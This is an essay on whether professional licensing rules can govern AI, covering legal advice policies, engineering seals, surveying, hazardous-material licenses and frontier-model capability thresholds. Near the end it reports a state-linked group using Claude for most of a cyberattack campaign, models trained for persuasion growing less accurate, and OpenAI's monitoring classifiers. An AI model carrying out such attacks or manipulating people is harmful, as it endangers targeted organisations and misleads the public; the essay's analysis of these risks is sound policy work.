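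When OpenAI amended its usage policies, Karan Singhal, who leads its work on health, said that the model's behavior had not changed. Yona, in *OpenAI Amends Usage Policies To Include Human Review Requirement for Legal Advice*, found that ChatGPT would still draft a contract, with a suggestion to consult a lawyer. OpenAI already had a similar restriction in March 2025, according to archived pages cited in PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded*. At that time, it kept one policy for everyone and another for those who built products on its models. A developer whose chatbot acted as a "longevity doctor" had quoted an earlier version of the rule in a forum thread, *API usage policy*, and worried about whether a professional had to review each message.

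Most likely, OpenAI had written the rule for developers, and merging the policies made it look like a rule for everyone. This matters in the Chicago case because Nippon Life argues that OpenAI's terms did not prohibit legal use before October 2025, and cites the omission as evidence of complicity. If the older rule bound only developers, the insurer is right that it did not bar Dela Torre from using ChatGPT for her case, which she began doing in January 2025. But the rule would also show that OpenAI knew about the issue, which arguably helps the insurer more.

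OpenAI has since reworded the rule so that it clearly applies to developers. *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective November 20, prohibits customers from building or offering AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a professional. It also prohibits implying that the AI holds professional credentials. The designer in Chicago therefore doesn't break the rules by pasting in her contract, but a start-up that uses the same model to sell contract advice to other designers needs to involve a lawyer.

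It is unclear how involved the lawyer must be. "Appropriate" could mean that a lawyer approves each answer, which is licensed sign-off, or that a lawyer helps design the product and checks a sample of answers. The policy also binds only OpenAI's customers, so OpenAI holds the start-up to a stricter standard than ChatGPT, which gives tailored advice to the public with no lawyer involved.

A separate rule, which does apply to ordinary users, forbids automating "high-stakes actions" in legal and other sensitive matters, including "submissions", without human review. An AI agent that filed motions by itself would break this rule. The reviewer does not have to be a lawyer, so Dela Torre would have complied by reading each motion before she filed it.

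Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in August 2025, treats legal guidance as a high-risk use whether or not the law requires a license for it. A business that offers such guidance to consumers must have a qualified professional review the output before it reaches them, and must disclose that it uses AI. These requirements do not apply when one business supplies guidance to another. Like OpenAI's rule, the policy leaves individuals free to ask Claude about their own contracts.

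Companies have less trouble with licensing when they sell to lawyers, who can check the work and take responsibility for it. In October 2026, Microsoft launched a product with more than 20 legal skills, including contract review and drafting. Microsoft was the fourth large AI company to enter the legal market in five months, according to *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026).

For everyone else, the companies rely on disclaimers. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use their terms to shift liability to users. The terms may protect a company against a user who sues over bad advice, but they are less obviously a defense against Nippon Life, which never agreed to them.

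### England and Wales license much less

OpenAI's phrase "advice that requires a license" covers a great deal in Illinois but very little in England and Wales. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities for authorized people: appearing in court on someone's behalf, conducting litigation, preparing certain documents (mainly for transferring land), preparing probate papers, notarial work and administering oaths. Doing any of them without authorization is a crime. Anyone may do most other legal work, including advising on contracts and writing wills, although separate laws regulate immigration advice and some claims services. The law also protects titles, so an unqualified adviser may not pose as a solicitor.

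An unlicensed person could therefore charge an English designer with the same kind of contract for answers to every question in the table. Under the counterfactual-human test, a chatbot could answer them too. Unlicensed people may also give most advice about a lawsuit. In a 2005 case about the tennis player Andre Agassi's taxes, the Court of Appeal held that conducting litigation means taking formal steps in the proceedings and does not include giving legal advice about them. On that reading, an unlicensed adviser in England could have told Dela Torre how to attack her settlement but could not have conducted the case for her.

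The test therefore gives opposite results for the same software in Chicago and London. Contract advice is not much safer in London, but the two legislatures chose different ways to protect consumers. An English client of an unlicensed adviser can sue for negligence, but the adviser need not carry insurance, and the Legal Ombudsman, which settles complaints against lawyers, generally cannot help.

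Litigation is reserved, so a company that wants to run court cases with AI does need authorization. In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorized Garfield.Law as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. Philip Young, a former commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a physicist, founded the firm to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court.

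A plumber with an unpaid bill of £900, for example, uploads the invoice. Garfield's system checks the documents and drafts a polite reminder for about £2. If the customer still does not pay, it drafts a formal warning and then the papers for a claim, and it can help the plumber prepare for a hearing. The client must approve each step. The system does not propose case law, because language models are especially likely to invent cases. A system with this restriction could not have produced the false *Carr v. Gateway* citation.

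The regulator authorized the firm rather than licensing the software. It first asked how Garfield would check quality, keep clients' information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and manage the risk of invented output. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the same minimum insurance as any other. Young planned to check every output at first and only samples later, much as Utah plans to do with prescription renewals. Unlike Utah, the regulator did not suspend any law to allow this.

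Garfield shows that a licensing system can accommodate AI if it licenses firms and holds people in them responsible. The conditions are favorable, though, because debt claims are repetitive, the sums are small, and the loser in a small claims case rarely has to pay the other side's legal fees. A system that handled child custody or deportation would have to do much more before checking only a sample of its work was enough. Accountability means that someone has agreed to pay when the system works badly and could lose a license, but it does not prove that the system works well.

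Garfield also helps only people who are owed money, so a customer who disputes a plumber's bill may have nothing better than a general chatbot.

### People without lawyers and the cost of bad filings

Most Americans with little money deal with legal problems alone. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, found in a 2021 survey that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, for 92 percent of the civil legal problems that seriously affected them. They sought a lawyer's help for only about a quarter of those problems. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that fewer than 10 percent of defendants in debt-collection suits had a lawyer, while nearly all plaintiffs did. Courts decided more than 70 percent of the suits by default, usually because the defendant never responded.

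David Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told Law360 that the trouble with any licensing system is access, and that people without lawyers often face institutions such as banks. A chatbot could prevent a default judgment just by telling a defendant to answer the complaint by the deadline. In much of the United States, telling that defendant what to write in the answer is practicing law.

The burden falls on courts and opponents. Kalish cites two studies that flagged AI-written text in more than 18 percent of filings by people representing themselves, and the share has risen every year since ChatGPT appeared. Programs that detect AI text make mistakes, and the figure does not show how many of those filings were bad or how many were clearer than the litigant could have written alone. People without lawyers filed half of all new federal appeals in 2025, according to Pierga, but the share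 was already about half before ChatGPT, and many of those appeals come from prisoners. So far, AI seems to have changed what people without lawyers file more than how many of them file.

The volume of filings is still a problem. Drafting a motion used to take days, which discouraged people from filing 20 of them. Now it takes minutes, but the opponent's lawyers still have to read and answer each one. Nippon Life puts its cost at about $300,000, which an individual without insurance or a legal department could not have afforded. Users have little reason to limit their filings, because they do not pay the other side's lawyers unless a judge orders it.

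Court records also show the burden of AI legal help better than its benefits. Frivolous motions stay on the docket, where anyone can count them. No court records it when a tenant drops a claim after learning from a chatbot that she has no case, or gets her deposit back with one good letter. Nobody has good figures for how often either happens, so it would be premature to say that the help outweighs the burden. But the unmet need for legal help is very large, and the burden comes from filings, which courts can control directly.

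Judges have started to do so. A Missouri appeals court ordered a man who represented himself to pay $10,000 for a frivolous appeal that cited invented cases, and a federal court in Michigan ordered another litigant to pay $2,900. In January 2026 the federal appeals court that covers Illinois declined to punish a man suspected of citing invented cases, but warned that "accuracy and honesty matter" whether or not a litigant has a lawyer. Judges can also require a persistent litigant to get permission before filing anything more. Fines do little against someone who has no money, so this requirement is probably more useful, and it would have limited Nippon Life's costs far sooner than a suit against OpenAI.

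Courts could also catch more errors in filings before anyone has to respond to them. Jonah Perlin, who teaches legal practice at Georgetown, told Pierga that the task is to make existing safeguards, such as checking citations, work at a larger scale. Software can now do much of that checking when a document arrives. Alaska's courts have worked with the company LawDroid on a chatbot for people without lawyers, and a federal court in New York offers one that guides users through its procedures. These chatbots are easier to keep accurate than a general one because the court knows its own rules, but they only help with procedure, not with deciding whether a case is worth bringing.

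Dela Torre needed to know whether the release was binding and the case closed, and her lawyer had told her that both were true. If ChatGPT had agreed with him, she might never have filed the first motion. But the licensing rule, applied strictly, would treat that correct reply as unauthorized practice too.

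## Engineering seals, surveying and what a signature guarantees

Since the 1960s, engineers have used programs to calculate whether a beam will hold. Nobody accuses these programs of practicing engineering, whereas a chatbot that tells a tenant her eviction notice is invalid may be practicing law. American law allows engineering programs as long as a licensed engineer puts a seal on the design and takes responsibility for it. Engineering therefore has long experience with something close to licensed sign-off, though its rules require more of the signer than a final check.

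### What the seal promises

A seal is a stamp, now often digital, with the engineer's name and license number. State rules differ, but engineers generally must seal the final plans, specifications and reports they give to clients or submit to public authorities. A city will not normally issue a building permit for an office tower without sealed structural drawings. Small projects are often exempt. In California, for instance, an unlicensed person may design an ordinary wood-frame house of up to two stories and a basement.

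Engineers may seal only work of which they were in "responsible charge". *Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers, defines the term as direct control and personal supervision. The engineer must take part from conception to completion, and reviewing drawings that someone else has finished is not enough. Illinois lets a therapist approve a treatment plan drafted by AI, but an engineer who approved an AI-drafted bridge design in the same way would not have been in responsible charge.

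Engineers who seal drawings risk their licenses, even over work they delegate. In 1981, two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed, killing 114 people. A change to the steel rods that held up the walkways had doubled the load on some of the connections, and the engineers approved the change without calculating its effect. Jack Gillum had sealed the structural drawings and left the details to a colleague, Daniel Duncan. Missouri revoked both men's licenses, and an appeals court held that Gillum could not pass his responsibility to Duncan.

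Boards can also impose milder penalties. In North Carolina, these include restricting an engineer's area of practice, requiring more education and ordering a new exam, according to the state transportation department's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026). Injured people can also sue the engineer for negligence.

### Designs that come from software

Structural engineers commonly use finite element programs, which divide a structure into thousands of small pieces and solve the equations for all of them together. Nobody could repeat that work by hand. The engineer's job is to choose the model and the loads, and to notice when the answer looks wrong.

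Engineers don't always notice errors in a computer analysis. In 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank during a test because a finite element analysis had underestimated the shear forces in some of its walls by 47 percent. The program had solved its equations, but the engineers had modeled those walls with pieces that were too large.

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI much like older software, as a tool that the state's engineering laws do not directly ban. But AI can take over more of the engineer's judgment. A finite element program tests a design that an engineer chose, while a generative system may propose the layout, materials and loads to consider.

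The strictest guidance comes from North Carolina's licensing board, in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). An engineer who uses AI must control the data that goes in, keep records of inputs and outputs, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Suppose an AI compares 10,000 layouts for a footbridge and proposes the lightest. An engineer with ordinary software can confirm that this bridge will carry its loads, but probably could not have found the layout without the AI. Public safety depends on the confirmation, so it would make sense to require engineers to reproduce the load calculations but not the search, a distinction the guidelines do not make.

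The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state licensing boards, adopted a position on AI in August 2025 (NCEES, *Licensure Exchange*, 2025). It calls for "independent checks" of AI output before anyone uses it and says that engineers must not use AI to work outside their competence. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its license holders in January 2026. Its cover letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), mentioned a "noticeable increase" across the country in plans and analyses generated with AI. The board had not made the statement part of Idaho's law or rules.

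NSPE's *PE Matters* (2025) announced a case study from the society's ethics board in which an engineer gives AI-drafted plans only a cursory review, and the client finds wrong dimensions and missing safety features. The board saw nothing wrong with using the tool, but concluded that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge.

NSPE also wants people who design, deploy or oversee AI that directly affects public safety to meet the standards of an engineering license. That requirement would cover many programmers, who have shown little interest in licensing. NCEES introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

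### Dangerous products that need no licensed engineer

Most American engineers work without a license. Many states exempt engineers who work on their employer's products, a rule called the industrial exemption. California's version covers manufacturers, mining companies, public utilities and other industrial corporations, but not their civil engineering. The usual justification is that the company is responsible for what it sells and that other regulators often check the product.

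| Design work | Does it usually need a licensed engineer? | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Steel frame of an airport terminal | Yes | Building permit |
| Flight-control software for an airliner | No | Federal certification of the aircraft |
| Brakes of a car | No | Federal safety standards and recalls |
| Insulin pump | No | FDA review |

Under the counterfactual-human test, an AI could therefore design an airliner's flight controls but not the terminal where passengers board. The lack of a license requirement for flight-control software means only that legislators rely on a different safeguard, which may itself fail. The software can still be dangerous. Faulty software contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

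The exemption also makes the test hard to apply, because it depends on who employs the engineer. A carmaker's own staff can design its brakes without a license, but an outside consultant who sells the same design may need one, even though the brakes are equally dangerous. A carmaker that rents an AI model could argue that the AI is doing in-house work, while a regulator could compare the model's developer to a consultant.

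The exemption sometimes leaves a real gap. In September 2018, Columbia Gas was replacing an old gas main in Lawrence, Massachusetts, under a plan that did not account for the pressure sensors on the old pipe. When workers disconnected that pipe, its pressure fell, and the control system sent more gas into the live network. The fires and explosions killed one person and sent 22 to the hospital. Massachusetts had not required a licensed engineer to seal the plan. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that it do so, and the state changed the law for gas work by the end of the year. A competent reviewer might well have asked about the sensors, though a seal alone would not have guaranteed that anyone did.

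### The North Carolina drone case

Much industrial engineering needs no license, but North Carolina requires one to sell an aerial photograph with a scale bar. Michael Jones, a photographer in Goldsboro, founded 360 Virtual Drone Services in 2017 and advertised "orthomosaic" maps, which software makes by combining overlapping photographs from a drone. Because the same point appears in several photographs, the software can calculate its position, which lets the user measure distances, areas and heights. A builder could use such a map to estimate how much gravel is in a pile.

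Jones had no surveyor's license. To get one with his high school equivalency diploma, he would need nine years of experience under a licensed surveyor, or seven plus an apprenticeship, and would have to pass at least two exams. The state board opened an investigation in December 2018 and wrote to him the following June that he was breaking the law. He gave conflicting testimony about whether he had ever sold a map. The Institute for Justice, which represented him, reports in *North Carolina Drones* that at least six drone businesses have received similar letters since 2018.

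Jones stopped developing the mapping business and sued the board in 2021, arguing that the First Amendment protected his maps. The board said he could sell aerial photographs, and even draw approximate property lines on them for marketing, as long as customers could not take measurements from them. In their first request to the Supreme Court, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Jones's lawyers Guidry, Gedge and Knight (2024) pointed out that anyone can measure distances and areas on Google Earth. The main difference is that a custom map is more up to date.

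In May 2024, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled for the board in *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Ritter*. Wynn (2024) wrote for a unanimous panel that the law regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally. He reasoned that measurable maps have economic and legal consequences, that Jones would sell them privately rather than speak in a public place, and that the state was not trying to suppress an unpopular opinion. North Carolina therefore had to show only a reasonable fit between the law and a substantial interest, and it could rely on common sense instead of specific evidence.

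Jones's own expert conceded that a faulty map could lead a client to buy the wrong amount of fencing or get into boundary disputes with neighbors. Wynn also cited a Massachusetts case in which condominium owners had to remove part of the structure because it extended 13.2 inches too far. Boundary mistakes can be expensive, but Jones was not offering to establish legal boundaries. A bad estimate of a gravel pile is a much smaller problem, and a builder can deal with it in the contract. Wynn accepted that a disclaimer might "perhaps" have been enough, but held that the state did not have to choose the least restrictive solution.

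The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on April 20, 2026, three weeks after it decided *Chiles v. Salazar*. In *Petition for Rehearing*, Guidry, Gedge and Knight (2026) argue that the Fourth Circuit's approach cannot survive that decision. Talk therapy is private and affects health, so two of the Fourth Circuit's three factors would have favored Colorado, yet Colorado lost. According to the petition, courts applying *Chiles* instead ask whether a law restricts speech only because of its close connection to unlawful conduct, and whether it restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to content. The second question would be a problem for North Carolina, where adding a scale bar to a photograph, a change in its content, can make it illegal to sell.

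The petition was still pending in mid-June, according to MGM Law's *Drones, Maps, and the First Amendment* (2026). If the Supreme Court refuses to hear the case, it will not be endorsing the Fourth Circuit's ruling, and a later Fourth Circuit panel could decide that *Chiles* has superseded that ruling. For now, the ruling binds federal courts in five states. Wynn noted that the Ninth and Eleventh Circuits had judged other licensing laws by an even more lenient test. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit ruled that Mississippi's surveying law was not exempt from First Amendment review just because it was a licensing law, and the Institute for Justice reports that the state's board then dropped its case against a mapping company.

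In Jones's business, software did the measuring. A website that turned customers' own drone photographs into measurable maps would do much the same work, and under the counterfactual-human test the state could restrict it too. North Carolina lets an unlicensed employee or assistant do surveying under the responsible charge of a licensed surveyor, so Jones could have made the same maps with the same software while working for one.

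### Whether professionals catch the machine's mistakes

Requiring a licensed professional's sign-off is less restrictive than a ban, but it protects the public only if the reviewer finds the errors. Some of the most useful experiments on this come from medicine. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published a study in Radiology in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. That rating was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main test.

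| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81 percent | 25 percent |
| Very experienced | 82 percent | 46 percent |

Experience helped, but even the best group made errors more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had first shown everyone ten correct suggestions, which may have encouraged trust, though a good product would also encourage it.

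Training does not reliably solve the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases with advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half the physicians received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73 percent on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85 percent for those whose advice had no planted errors.

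Explanations may not help much either. In a 2023 JAMA study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 American hospital clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians diagnosed 73 percent of cases correctly on their own, but accuracy fell by 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. It still fell by 9 points when they also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, even though those parts were often plainly irrelevant. This should worry boards that rely on documentation to make AI output checkable, which is the approach in the NCEES statement.

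These tests used written cases and images and included far more errors than a good system would make, so they do not predict how often a licensed professional will miss a mistake at work. Engineers also have an advantage over radiologists because they can often check a result by a separate method. If an AI proposes a beam that is too thin, a short calculation will show it. A missing load is harder to find, since the calculation will look correct without it. Responsible charge addresses this better than a final review, because an engineer who has chosen the loads before seeing the AI's design is more likely to notice that one is missing.

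### When a signature becomes empty

An engineer in responsible charge of ten designs a month may not be able to be in responsible charge of a hundred. Say she needs three hours to check the design of a retaining wall, including the soil report, the drainage and a calculation of her own, so she can check 13 in a 40-hour week. If her firm starts using AI and sends her 100 a week, she has 24 minutes for each. She could spot a missing page in that time, but she would have to take most of the calculations on trust.

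Health insurance provides an extreme example. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, using a system that flagged claims for denial, had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. No doctor could read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the signature on such a denial shows that a licensed person was available to sign, but not that anyone reviewed the file.

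It would be better to limit signatures according to how long an independent check of that kind of work takes than to set a fixed number, since one foundation may take ten minutes to check and another two weeks. North Carolina's guidelines set no maximum, but they require the engineer to be involved throughout a project, which implies one.

Giving reviewers more time may not be enough when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in images that resembled airport X-rays. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A reviewer may likewise miss a larger share of an AI's mistakes as the AI improves. The public can still be safer because the AI makes fewer mistakes, but less of that safety then comes from the reviewer.

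Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics found that experienced doctors performing colonoscopies without AI detected precancerous growths in 28 percent of patients before the clinics introduced AI and 22 percent afterward. The study was not a randomized trial, so something else may have caused the drop. But a board that expects engineers to reproduce an AI's output should probably require them to practice doing the work without AI.

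Airports test their screeners by inserting images of fake weapons among the real bags. Engineering firms could test their reviewers the same way by giving them some deliberately faulty designs, as long as the firms removed those designs before construction. A reviewer's signature would offer real protection if they caught nine out of ten faulty designs, but little if they caught two.

### What the credential asserts

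An engineer's seal means that the signer controlled the work and made or supervised the decisions, even if others did part of it. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* argues that licensing systems have no vocabulary for what a credential means when the substance of the work did not come from its holder, which is too strong a claim for engineering. But the seal doesn't show whether the signer actually exercised that control. An engineer who set the loads and rejected two of the AI's proposals would stamp the drawings in the same way as one who glanced at the finished file.

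Written assurances have the same weakness. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), a report for engineering companies, says that its author used AI to support the analysis and drafting, and that the conclusions reflect the author's "independent judgment and responsibility". That may well be true, but readers have to take the author's word for it.

The article also predicts a problem with fees, because the limited supply of license holders keeps the price of signed work high even as AI makes the work much cheaper to produce. An engineer might then earn the old fee for much less effort, which would give firms a reason to send each license holder as many designs as possible.

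Besides strict liability, the article suggests narrower credentials, each covering a particular way of working with AI. It bases these on aviation, where a pilot needs both a general certificate and a "type rating" for certain aircraft. A structural engineer might similarly qualify to sign off steel connections designed with one program, after showing that they can find its typical mistakes. The rating would have to expire when the developer changed the program substantially, so engineers could spend a lot of time renewing it.

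Another suggestion is to audit the whole workflow, including the software and the people around it. The article has no data on how well this would work, but the experiments on deference make it the more promising idea. Many of the doctors who followed bad advice were competent, and testing their knowledge alone would not have predicted the failure. An auditor could look at how many designs each engineer seals, how long the checks take, and whether engineers record their own assumptions before they see the AI's answer.

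## Hazardous materials and the dangerous tasks that need no license

Licenses for hazardous materials mostly cover contact with the material, whereas an engineering license covers judgment, even if the engineer only produces a drawing. A toxicologist needs no permit to explain why an insecticide is poisonous to people, so under the counterfactual-human test a chatbot may explain it too. The test also places few limits on AI use in hacking, biological design and mass persuasion, because people generally need no license for those either.

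### What the licenses attach to

| License | What a person may not do without it | What the license leaves open to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticide applicator certification | Use a restricted pesticide, except under a certified applicator's supervision | Explaining what the pesticide does |
| Registration and clearance for listed pathogens | Possess, use or transfer a listed pathogen, or be able to get hold of one | Teaching and writing about it |
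| Reactor operator's license | Work the controls that change a reactor's power, or direct the people who do | Explaining or simulating a reactor |

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classifies the more hazardous pesticides for "restricted use". The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, prohibits using one or making it available for use outside the certification rules. Certified applicators may also supervise others, and the definition of a commercial applicator, reprinted by J. J. Keller, covers anyone who "uses or supervises the use" of these products. EPA (2017) revised the rules to raise the standards for applicators and strengthen safety training for the uncertified workers under them. A farm that applies these products with a driverless sprayer still needs a certified applicator, because the sprayer is equipment that a person is responsible for using.

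California goes further and requires an adviser's license for anyone who recommends pesticides to growers. The counterfactual-human test would therefore restrict a chatbot that told a Fresno almond grower what to spray, but not one that gave the same answer in a state that licenses only the spraying.

The rules on pathogens cover a federal list that includes the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. A laboratory must register before it can hold any pathogen on the list. Each person with access needs government approval, which follows a security risk assessment by the Attorney General, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. "Access" includes the ability to gain possession, so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval even if he never opens it. The laboratory must also have a Responsible Official, who oversees compliance. If that person leaves,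 the regulations allow the laboratory to keep its listed pathogens only if it appoints another cleared person.

A registered laboratory that lets an AI plan experiments and a robot carry them out still needs its registration, and the staff who can reach the samples still need clearance. The definition of access arguably also covers a scientist in another building who can order the robot to move a vial. The Attorney General cannot run a background check on an AI, so the laboratory would be responsible for what the AI did. Licensing works fairly well here because the robot handling the pathogen is in a building that someone is responsible for.

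Other laws restrict dangerous knowledge without relying on professional licenses. The government classifies some nuclear weapons information, and export controls limit who may receive certain technical data. A federal statute also makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that they use it in a violent crime. That law is hard to apply to a chatbot because the chatbot has no intent that a court would recognize, and its developer usually does not know what a particular user is planning.

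### Reactors that depend less on their operators

Reactor operators traditionally face the most demanding requirements of the three. eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* requires applicants to pass a written exam and an operating test, and to have made at least five significant changes to reactor controls in training, at the plant or on a simulator. Operators need a medical exam every two years. The license is required for operating "controls", meaning mechanisms that directly affect a reactor's power or its reactivity, a measure of whether the chain reaction is growing or dying down. A trainee may operate the controls without a license if a licensed operator is present and directing.

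The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has created a much lighter license for some new plants. Its rule, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), took effect on April 29, 2026. It covers a class of plants, described in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, that can get through an accident safely without human action. The owner must show that no credible human error could disable the safety features and that nobody would have to operate them by hand if equipment failed.

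At these plants, "generally licensed" operators replace individually licensed ones, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. They don't have to apply to the NRC for a license. Under the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, anyone whose job may involve using the controls is licensed automatically, but only at the plants where that person works. The government largely no longer screens each operator for skill, but the NRC can suspend the license for a willful violation, dangerous conduct or a failed drug test.

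eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* also lets software do some of the work. A plant may adjust its output to follow demand if an operator, an automatic protection system or an automated control system can immediately refuse an unsafe request. But only a licensed person may manipulate the controls, and one must directly supervise most changes to the reactor core.

A proposed rule for microreactors and other low-consequence designs would go further. The NRC published it on May 1, 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The NRC's summary says the rule would let applicants design for remote or autonomous operation. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet. The draft in the Federal Register (2026) keeps separate licensing rules for plants that depend on their operators.

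President Trump ordered the NRC to finish overhauling its rules by November 23, according to *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (Nuclear News, 2026). The microreactor rule was not final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under that order. American rules therefore already allow plants that rely less on licensed operators, but running one with no operator at the controls was still a proposal.

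Under both rules, the NRC asks for evidence about the reactor. A company that installed an excellent AI in the control room of a 1980s plant would still need the same licensed operators, because the plant's safety depends partly on what they do. The owner of a self-reliant plant has to show that even bad operation could not cause a disaster, which is better protection than a test of the operator's skill. This approach works only where engineers can physically limit the harm, and nobody can redesign the world's software so that a successful attack on it would be harmless.

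### Dangerous work that nobody licenses

An American needs no license to look for flaws in software or to write a program that exploits one. Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime whether the person is an expert or an amateur. Since 2022, Singapore has required a license to sell penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to try to break into its systems. Elsewhere, there is usually no license on which to base the counterfactual-human test.

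Biology has a similar gap. The pathogen rules cover listed organisms and some genetic material that could produce them, but not a file containing a genetic sequence. A person needs no license to design a sequence on a computer. The law applies later, when somebody makes or obtains the organism.

Persuasion needs no license either, and an American legislature would struggle to require one. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), the Supreme Court threw out the punishment of a union leader who had not registered with Texas before asking workers to join a union. Someone can argue with strangers about immigration all day without registering, although lobbyists do have to register.

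One reason for these gaps is that legislatures had little to gain from licensing work that few people could do well. Suppose an expert needs a week to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A hundred flaws would take one expert about two years, so the shortage of experts limits the damage. An attacker with AI can run a hundred copies of a program at once, one for each flaw. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work.

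The number of people reached matters for persuasion too. In a 2025 study in Science, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Further training for persuasion made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the most persuasive methods tended to make them less accurate. A human canvasser might learn the same techniques but could use them on only a few dozen people a day.

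It would make more sense to regulate the AI systems that created the new risk than to license people for these tasks. A legislature could close the gap through licensing, since the test would then apply to AI as well, but that would be a roundabout way to restrict software. Thousands of security researchers, many of them unpaid volunteers who report flaws to the companies affected, would need permission for work that has mostly made everyone safer.

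OpenAI's usage policy already separates the two problems by mentioning a license in its rule on tailored advice but not in its bans on developing weapons and malicious hacking. A company with a federal explosives license may lawfully make explosives, but it still needs an exception from OpenAI to use ChatGPT to develop weapons.

### Thresholds based on what a model can do

Developers mostly use capability thresholds for the most serious risks. They name a hazard, decide what level of ability would be dangerous, test the model, and add safeguards if it reaches that level. These thresholds don't depend on whether a human would need a license for the task.

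OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a detailed example. Under the April 2025 version, a hazard qualifies for tracking if it could plausibly kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and if it meets several other conditions. OpenAI tracked three such hazards and set two levels for each.

| Hazard | "High" | "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives meaningful help to people with basic training in creating a known threat | Helps experts create a dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process through laboratory equipment without people |
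| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people |
| AI that improves AI | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

For biology, OpenAI compared what a person could do with the model to what the same person could do with the tools available in 2021. A model that could find out why a beginner's experiments kept failing might count as High, but one that only repeated a textbook would not, however alarming its answers looked. OpenAI ran automated tests first, followed by closer examination by experts. An internal safety group reviewed the results and recommended safeguards, and the company's leaders made the decision. Models rated High needed safeguards in place before release,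 and those rated Critical also needed them during development.

OpenAI applied the framework in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High anyway. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, used a fast program to flag conversations about biology, and used a slower one to check whether the flagged answers were dangerous. It could also ban users. These safeguards allowed most biology questions, whereas requiring a license for biological advice would have restricted students asking about cell division.

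Thresholds can also cover too little. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion, but the 2025 version dropped it and left the problem to the company's usage rules. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Both companies set their own thresholds and decided whether their own models had reached them. Tests can also miss abilities that a determined user would find. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

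Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, mostly require companies to set their own thresholds. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they will do about it. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The definition includes incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. It also includes conduct that would be murder or theft if a human committed it, but cyberattacks count without this comparison to human conduct.

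The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Companies can show compliance by following a July 2025 code of practice, under which they define levels of risk in terms of capabilities. Every signatory must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. In both laws, computing power mainly determines which developers have duties. It is only a rough guide to danger, because a better training method can produce a more capable model with less computing power.

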